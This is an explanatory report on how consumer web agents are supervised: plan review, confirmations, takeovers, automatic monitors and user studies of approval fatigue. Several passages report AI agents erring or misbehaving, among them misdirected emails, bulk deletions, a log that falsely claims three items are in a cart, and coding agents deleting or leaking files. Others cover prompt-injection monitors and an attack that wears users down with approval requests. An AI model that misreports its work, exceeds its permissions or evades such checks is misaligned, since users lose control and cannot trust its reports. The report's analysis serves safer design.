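Google also lets shoppers set a target price for a product. When the price drops far enough, the shopper gets an alert and a review page with the original price, the new price and the target. Google always asks the shopper to review the purchase before tapping "Buy for me", so reaching the target doesn't trigger a purchase by itself. If the final total is then higher than the one the shopper confirmed, Google cancels the purchase. This catches a late price rise but not a wrong item, for which Google refers the buyer to the merchant. Because the shopper has to approve the purchase, they can also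 miss a bargain while asleep, which an intent mandate signed beforehand would avoid.

### Checking the plan

Gemini in Chrome shows a plan before it starts. The user checks whether Gemini has understood the request, the page and any personal details, then clicks "Start Task", according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. In Manual mode, Claude presents a plan listing the websites it will use and the approach it will take, and the user can approve it or ask for changes. After approval, Claude works alone within the plan but still asks before some steps, such as downloading a file.

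A misunderstanding is easiest to correct when the user reviews the agent's plan. If the agent has read "leaving after four" as "arriving after four", the user can fix the error before the agent has contacted anyone. But the plan can't include a fee that the agent hasn't found yet. Reviewing a plan also wouldn't have helped the user in Boston, whose agent understood the date correctly but clicked the wrong row of the calendar.

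### Confirming a single action

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published when Operator was released in January 2025, describes a test of the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food. Only the food order involved a purchase, so a spending limit would have done little to prevent the other four.

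OpenAI then trained the model to ask before actions with outside effects. On average, across 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain how it got this figure. If errors are equally common whether or not the agent asks, a 90% cut would require users to catch about 98% of the errors they are shown (0.90 / 0.92), which is a lot to expect of people who delegated the task to save time.

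Operator's instructions, which Willison published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, told it to ask the user before the last step of a task but not before "adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps". When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model later in 2025, it trained the new version on examples of when to ask and when to refuse, though a model can still misjudge a case unlike any of its examples.

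Software outside the model could require the agent to ask for confirmation, but it would have to know which clicks matter. As Chen and colleagues point out, a simple click can carry a high risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A click that opens a menu and one that pays for a flight may both reach the software as a pair of coordinates. A direct interface makes risky actions easier to identify, because a function name such as "place order" describes the action.

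ChatGPT's cloud browser now asks in the chat before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user financially or legally. When ChatGPT uses a website's own tools, it must also explain what sensitive information it wants to share, with whom and why. OpenAI requires it to ask immediately before sharing the information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. Google aims to have Gemini ask before it sends messages, submits forms or changes data. In October 2025, Perplexity described a similar design for Comet, in which the assistant asks for confirmation before it sends an email or places an order.

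A user can catch an error at confirmation only if the message shows it. "Pay $300 to the airline?" would not have revealed the wrong date. A summary written by the model can also repeat the model's mistake, so the harness should copy the product, date and total from the order page into the confirmation.

### Taking over for passwords and payments

In a takeover, the user works directly on the page. Gemini in Chrome may hand the browser to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The user sees the real checkout, including any insurance the agent overlooked, but may look only at the box they need to fill in. In one example in Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the agent prepares a coffee order and leaves only the confirmation to the user.

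Passwords need different handling because the aim is to keep them from the model. Before ChatGPT's cloud browser shows its secure sign-in form, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address and the live page. With the user's permission, Gemini in Chrome can have Google's password manager sign in without showing Gemini the password.

Neither method limits what the agent does once it is signed in. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the login also stays active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. Someone who signs in to check one electricity bill may therefore leave the account open to the agent longer than they intended.

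### Pausing and stopping

Gemini in Chrome stops when the user clicks "Stop" or closes the tab it is using. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the conversation or switches off the computer. Someone used to Gemini could easily think that closing the ChatGPT conversation stops the task.

Operator had a stricter arrangement called watch mode, which paused it on sensitive sites, such as email services, whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, also had a watch mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI has since replaced that product with ChatGPT Work, according to a guide from Spur, a company that sells chatbots. Watch mode let the user interrupt a mistake as it happened, but it also prevented the agent from working on sensitive sites while the user was away.

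A stop button prevents further actions but doesn't undo completed ones. If the agent has already clicked "Pay now", stopping it may even make things worse, because it can no longer check whether the order went through. The button should work through the harness or the operating system, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

### Automatic monitors

A monitor is a second program, often another AI model, that checks the agent's work while the user is doing something else. In Claude's Auto mode, the check can block an action that looks unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking about each step. The extra checking uses more of the subscriber's allowance.

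Operator's monitor scanned the screen for prompt injections and paused the agent when it flagged one. It detected 76 of 77 test attacks. OpenAI had raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day after testers found new attacks, so the final score may partly reflect attacks the developers already knew about.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms are independent, a task with 50 screens has about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every attack it caught, and users might reasonably start to dismiss its warnings.

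These monitors check for attacks and unsafe actions. Booking a ticket for the wrong Friday is neither, so a monitor would need the user's original request and the order details to catch the mistake.

### The record and the means of undoing

The sites that Gemini in Chrome visits during a task appear in the browser's history with an icon. Claude's extension keeps a history of permissions. When ChatGPT uses a website's tools, the conversation lists that activity in order. These records help a user reconstruct what happened, but a list of visited pages doesn't show whether the agent left a box ticked.

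Whether a user can undo a purchase depends mostly on the seller. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* explains how to find orders made with Gemini, but returns are subject to the merchant's rules. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that a user can reverse them all at once. This could restore 200 email labels with one click, but it can't recall an email that someone has already read.

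### Where the products differ

The table compares three browser agents as their providers' help pages describe them.

| Step | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a new site | Asks by default | Lists sites in the plan in Manual mode | Chooses sites, but aims to ask before those with highly sensitive financial or health data |
| Signing in | Secure form hidden from the model | Needs permission to enter sensitive information | Password manager, with permission |
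| Paying | Asks first | Prohibited | May hand over to the user |
| Deleting permanently | Asks before actions that are hard to reverse | Prohibited | Aims to ask before changing data |

Google's own products also handle checkout differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Gemini's Task mode, which Google made free in six countries in November 2026, can sign in with stored passwords and pay by card, although it sometimes leaves the last click to the user. Users therefore can't rely on Task mode to hand over the checkout as Gemini in Chrome does.

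Anthropic's guide contradicts itself on whether Claude always asks before entering sensitive information. It warns that Claude never pauses to ask in Skip mode, but also says that in every mode Claude needs explicit permission to enter such information. A cautious user would assume Claude won't ask in Skip mode.

Platforms for companies that build their own agents use much the same design as these products. The agent stops before a consequential action, shows a person what it proposes and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request a simple approval or return control so that the person can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each function call. Editing is better than a yes-or-no question because a user who spots the wrong date can correct it without restarting the task. The design's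 adoption by several companies shows that it is practical, but it may still catch few errors.

Many developers also want to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable, but proving this takes more evidence than one user can collect. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a user would have to see about 300 independent runs without a failure. With a weekly grocery order, that would take almost six years. A provider can combine the records of many users, but the result may not apply to a shop that few of them use.

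### When an agent should ask

An interruption is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the probability that the agent is about to make an error, L is the loss if it does, d is the chance that the user would notice the error when asked, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose, for illustration, that an interruption takes a minute and a half of the user's time, worth 50 cents, that the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and that the user notices 60% of the errors.

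| Action | Loss from an error | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a search filter | €0.20, for repeating the search | €0.006 | No |
| Placing a refundable €60 order | €8, for postage and time | €0.24 | No |
| Placing a non-refundable €900 order | €900 | €27 | Yes |

For the 900-euro order, the agent should ask unless it gets fewer than about one in 1,080 such orders wrong. For the refundable 60-euro order, it should ask only if it gets more than about one in ten wrong. A confusing checkout at a new shop might push the error rate that high, so the agent may need to ask before a purchase on one site but not before the same purchase on another.

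The value of a confirmation request depends as much on the user's chance of noticing a mistake as on the size of the possible loss. If the request gives only the price, the user can't notice a wrong date, so asking won't catch that mistake even for a 900-euro flight. Adding the date to the request would help more than asking twice.

Waiting for an answer can also cost money. Suppose the Vienna tickets cost 82 euros and there is a 10% chance that they will sell out before the user replies, leaving only tickets that cost 40 euros more. Asking then costs 4.50 euros instead of 50 cents, but is expected to save only 2.46 euros. The agent should therefore buy the tickets without asking, provided the user has authorised purchases up to that price. For the 900-euro order, asking would still be worthwhile.

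When an agent weighs the possible loss from an action to decide whether to ask for confirmation, it should include harm to other people. If it wrongly tells a guesthouse owner that its user is no longer coming, the owner may give the room away. An agent that counted only the user's money would ask too rarely before sending messages.

### What a refund changes

If the 60-euro order were non-refundable, an error would cost 60 euros instead of 8. The expected saving from a question would rise to 1.80 euros, so the agent should ask.

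A refund helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. Let V be the price, r the probability that the user manages to undo the purchase, and u the cost of undoing it. The expected loss from an error is

L = (1 − r)V + ru

For the 60-euro order, asking is worthwhile if r is below about 83%. Someone who often misses return deadlines should therefore have the agent ask even about refundable orders.

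An agent may need to ask the user before an expensive purchase even when cancellation is free. Suppose a 900-euro flight can be cancelled within 24 hours, cancelling takes 5 euros' worth of the user's time, and the user would notice a mistake in time 80% of the time. The expected loss from an error is 184 euros, and asking first saves 5.52 euros on average. The user would have to undo about 98.7% of mistakes in time for asking to stop being worthwhile.

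An agent can also make its actions easier to reverse. It can save a message as a draft, move files to the bin instead of erasing them, or choose a fare that allows cancellation. Each lets the user check the action when it suits them.

### Matching the control to the action

The table applies this reasoning to six kinds of action. The evidence is thin, and most rows depend partly on judgement.

| Action | Suggested control | Basis |
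|---|---|---|
| Reading | A site limit, with a question before the agent opens health or financial accounts | Judgement: a wrong page usually costs seconds. Google also aims to ask before opening such accounts |
| Filling in | No question for ordinary details, but one before sensitive data leaves the browser | OpenAI and Anthropic both require this question. Nobody can reliably recall data once a site has it |
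| Messaging | The user sees the recipient and full text before sending | One of Operator's five serious errors was a misdirected email. Extending this to routine messages is a judgement |
| Paying | A cap for the whole task, plus confirmation of item, date and total when the rule above calls for it | The worked example, which uses assumed figures |
| Deleting | Use of the bin where possible, and confirmation with a list of what will go. The user makes permanent deletions | Operator twice removed email labels in bulk, a similar kind of error. Anthropic prohibits permanent deletion |
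| Changing access | The user takes over | Judgement: one change can disable other controls. OpenAI only asks for confirmation |

The last row is stricter than most current products. If an agent shares a folder with the wrong person or lets another app read the user's email, the harm may continue for months before anyone notices. Users rarely need to make such changes, so making them personally takes little effort. An agent that could change its own permissions could also raise its spending cap or turn off its confirmation questions.

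Some clicks belong in more than one row. Submitting a rental application sends personal data and a message to the landlord, and may also charge a fee. The agent should apply the strictest control that any of these actions requires.

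## How well people supervise web agents

The worked example for when an agent should ask for confirmation assumed that users notice 60% of the errors they are shown. Most experiments have found lower rates, in one case about 14%. Even at 14%, asking before the 900-euro order would save about 6 euros on average and cost 50 cents, so asking before large purchases still makes sense. But the experiments used test websites, simulated errands or programming tasks, and none measured how often people miss a wrong date in a real booking.

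### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compared people working alone with people supervising an agent. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The participants didn't know that the study was about dark patterns.

The supervisors watched a recording of Operator, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording but could not take over the browser. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

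Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. The researchers report that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their detailed results show gains in only ten. In the other four, everyone avoided the pattern in both conditions. Supervisors did worse in the remaining two tasks, but only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so those declines could easily be due to chance.

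Some of the improvement was probably Operator's own work. In an earlier phase without supervisors, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings matched those runs, people supervising the 11 tasks mostly watched Operator do the right thing. The five tasks in which it stopped are a better test of the supervisors, because the decision was theirs:

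| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected option | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Across these five, avoidance rose from 33% to 54%, so pausing for confirmation seems to help, though supervisors still fell for the pattern nearly half the time. Some of them avoided it without recognising it, because they stopped Operator and left the task undone as soon as it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

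Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Four participants looked only at the product Operator had picked. One accepted its choice of trash bags, but after returning to the website suspected that the bags were smaller and said they would not have chosen them. These supervisors mostly judged whether one product looked acceptable instead of comparing products as a person shopping alone does.

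The two panels made this harder. Eight people described switching back and forth between them and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had done something. Several wanted the agent to offer a few options and let them choose. That would help with the trash bags if the best product was among them.

### Checking a finished task

Many users won't watch the agent work and will check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent from Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company.

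In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way, but 16 of 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log when it said three items were in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

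The researchers suspected that the record of steps was too long to check, so in the second study they tried three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A written explanation of the answer linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family didn't want guest passes.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | All judgements correct | Average time |
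|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can take the right steps on the right website and still copy the wrong price.

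In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and compared this interface with the ordinary record. Twelve new participants used each interface to judge two right answers and two wrong ones.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
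| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. People found errors faster, but the sample is so small that this could be chance. The increase in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is more worrying, though the size of that increase is very uncertain with so few participants.

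The green check marks beside each requirement may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. A checklist that the agent fills in about its own work can be wrong in the same way as its closing message.

### Feeling sure is a poor guide

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence in more detail, with a coding agent instead of a web agent. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

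Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill in the programming language was associated with better results, but experience with AI agents was not. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

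Some failures are visible, such as a declined card. Others are hidden, such as a booking for the wrong Friday, because the airline's confirmation page looks the same as it would for the right one. Seeing a visible failure doesn't reliably keep users alert for hidden ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small and some tasks were harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the tasks.

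### Approving a day of errands

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a consumer's agent. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it handled email, a trip and some purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's goals and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or adding $12 travel insurance.

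One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Group | Questions per person | Unrequested actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18 | 40% |
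| Model flags actions | 10 | 46% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 60% |

Cutting the questions from 18 to ten did not make people stricter. Half of the group asked ten questions approved the travel insurance, compared with about a third of the group asked 18. The actions flagged by the model had the same neutral descriptions as in the first group and carried no warning, so participants may not have realised that these actions had been flagged.

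People who set their own rules were the least protected, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The strictest people had chosen "never" for some categories and so were asked less often, which would raise the approval rate. But that can't explain why people who set their own rules let more unrequested actions through in total.

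Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which a real user might welcome. Excluding the phone call, people asked to approve every action still let through 32% of the unrequested actions, and people who saw only flagged actions let through 40%. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people more permissive. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so long-term fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation.

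### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without checking them after being asked many times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test, which used the company's programming agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

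The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because five in six testers missed the dangerous command even early on. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may give them more to disagree with. Either way, the higher rejection rate is another reason to show users the plan first.

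Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. New users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from early 2026. By about 750 sessions, that share is over 40%, and users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, up from 5%, according to the site jc-aiwiki. These users may have learned to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. But people who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other beginners at the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

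In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The reports weren't about web tasks, but problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. People post such reports when something goes wrong, so the numbers don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

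The two problems need different remedies. Someone who has switched off all questions might accept a few important ones, but even an alert user needs more context than "Allow this action?" *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found requests with no more context than this in ChatGPT Actions, a feature that let ChatGPT call outside services, and in the default settings of the agent Manus.

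### Why asking more often can catch fewer errors

An extra question gives the user a chance to catch one more error, but it also uses up some of the attention available for other questions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this trade-off. It is a simulation, not a study of people. The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ earlier questions is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

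The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of questions they can answer before they tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, 80% after 35 questions and 20% from the 65th question onwards. Software that asks about too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, but asking about too many tires the reviewer, who then approves more of the dangerous ones.

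Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, after a mix of fixed rules and an AI model had scored each action's risk.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 questions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 questions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

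The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the actions were deliberately difficult and two thirds of them needed approval or blocking. Asking about most actions makes sense when so many are dangerous. Harmful actions are much rarer in everyday errands, so the best share to ask about would probably be much smaller.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of them harmful. If it asks the user about all 200, the user stops reading and catches one of the four harmful actions. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, which include three of the harmful ones, the user catches nine in ten of the harmful actions shown, or 2.7 on average.

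| Policy | Harmful actions shown | Share caught | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 200 | 4 | 25% | 1 |
| Ask about the 10 riskiest | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |

Asking about all 200 actions would work as well only if the user caught 67.5% of the harmful ones. The advantage of asking fewer questions also depends on how well the software picks out risky actions. If only one of the ten actions it asked about were harmful, the user would catch 0.9 harmful actions on average, slightly fewer than by answering all 200 questions.

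The model and the example both assume that the user is very alert at first. Anthropic's test casts doubt on this, because its testers caught only about 17% of harmful actions early on. At that rate, the ten questions would catch an average of only 0.5 of the four harmful actions. Asking about all 200 actions would catch about 0.3, if the rate fell to 5% after 50 questions and the harmful actions were spread evenly. Asking fewer questions would still be better, but more than three of the four harmful actions would go through. Yan's participants didn't become stricter when they were asked fewer questions, although 18 questions may be too few to tire anyone.

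An attacker could also deliberately tire a user with approval requests. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time if the software requests approval for 88% of routine actions, and never succeeds if it requests approval for 26%. A malicious shop might try this with a long series of pages that each require approval, but nobody has tested the attack on people.

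### Should people stay in the loop?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. Someone who delegates a task gets less practice at it and knows less about the current situation when something goes wrong. For example, a traveller who has let an agent book their flights for two years may not know which fees to look for. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice and awareness as an "irony of automation" in 1983.

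Mitchell and colleagues add that bad supervision could also make agents worse. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They describe this feedback loop as possible but do not report observing it.

They propose six groups of remedies:

- Deliberate friction, such as having users record their own decision before they see the agent's.
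- Better choices about what needs approval, such as reviewing related actions as a batch.
- Monitoring of the supervisor, for example by planting known errors to see whether they catch them.
- Training, including regular practice at doing the task without AI.
- Breaks, rotation and shared shifts.
- Roles that reward careful review and keep it separate from any benefit from approval.

Most of these remedies suit an organisation better than a private user, who has no colleague to take the next shift. A private user could easily write down the date, budget and essential conditions before seeing the agent's choice, and software could then compare the order with them. Planted errors could work in a consumer product if the provider revealed each one immediately, but frequent fake mistakes would annoy people who chose an agent to save time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring people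 at work is a form of surveillance.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while a task is still under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They consider these necessary but not enough, because people seldom read explanations closely and may trust an agent more just because it explains itself. The results with the new Magentic-UI interface support this point.

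The third objection is that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that approvals from inattentive users are a poor guide for training them. This reply is convincing against the claim that models will need no supervision, but weaker against the more modest proposal to have software do most of the checking.

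### The case for automatic review

In Anthropic's test, an automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. Anthropic made this review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the review to most Claude apps.

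A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% on this test, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the same experiment. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a similar reviewer, reports that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. That suggests automatic review can be fairly unobtrusive, at least in programming.

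Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps using manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands.

A separate test by the company Trajectory Labs included prompt injections on web pages. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with automatic review. Without the review, only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. Willison agrees that automatic review is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubts that any reviewer could catch an instruction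 to install an ordinary-looking package that secretly steals data.

In Yan's experiment, people were better than the model at letting necessary actions through, but worse at noticing when an action went beyond the request. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the 11 that the user's goals required. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped every unrequested action, but the assistant would have completed only eight of the required ones (73%). When people made the final decision, the assistant completed 97% of the required actions but also 46% of the unrequested ones.

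This suggests that software should block clear dangers and check a web agent's order against the user's request, while the user makes the few decisions that depend on what they want. Each question to the user should also include what looks wrong, for example "You didn't ask for this insurance. Add it for $12?" None of these experiments tested that combination on real purchases.

### Tested and untested remedies

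| Remedy | Result so far | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent so that a person decides | Better avoidance of most dark patterns | Mock websites, 22 people |
| Specification linked to the agent's record | No more errors caught, and more confidence in wrong answers | Web research, 12 people |
| Showing people only flagged actions | Fewer questions, but no stricter decisions | Simulated errands, 113 people across all groups |
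| Rules that users write in advance | More unrequested actions carried out | The same errands |
| Automatic review | Far more dangerous commands caught | Programming, 1,053 people |
| Holding changes back for a final review | Agents reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks | Files on a computer |
| Recording a decision first, planted errors, breaks and rotation | Proposed for supervising agents | No test with web agents |

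Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The user reviews everything once at the end instead of approving each command. In a trial on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from users.

A web agent can work this way only until it sends a message or places an order, because the user's software can't hold back changes on someone else's computer.
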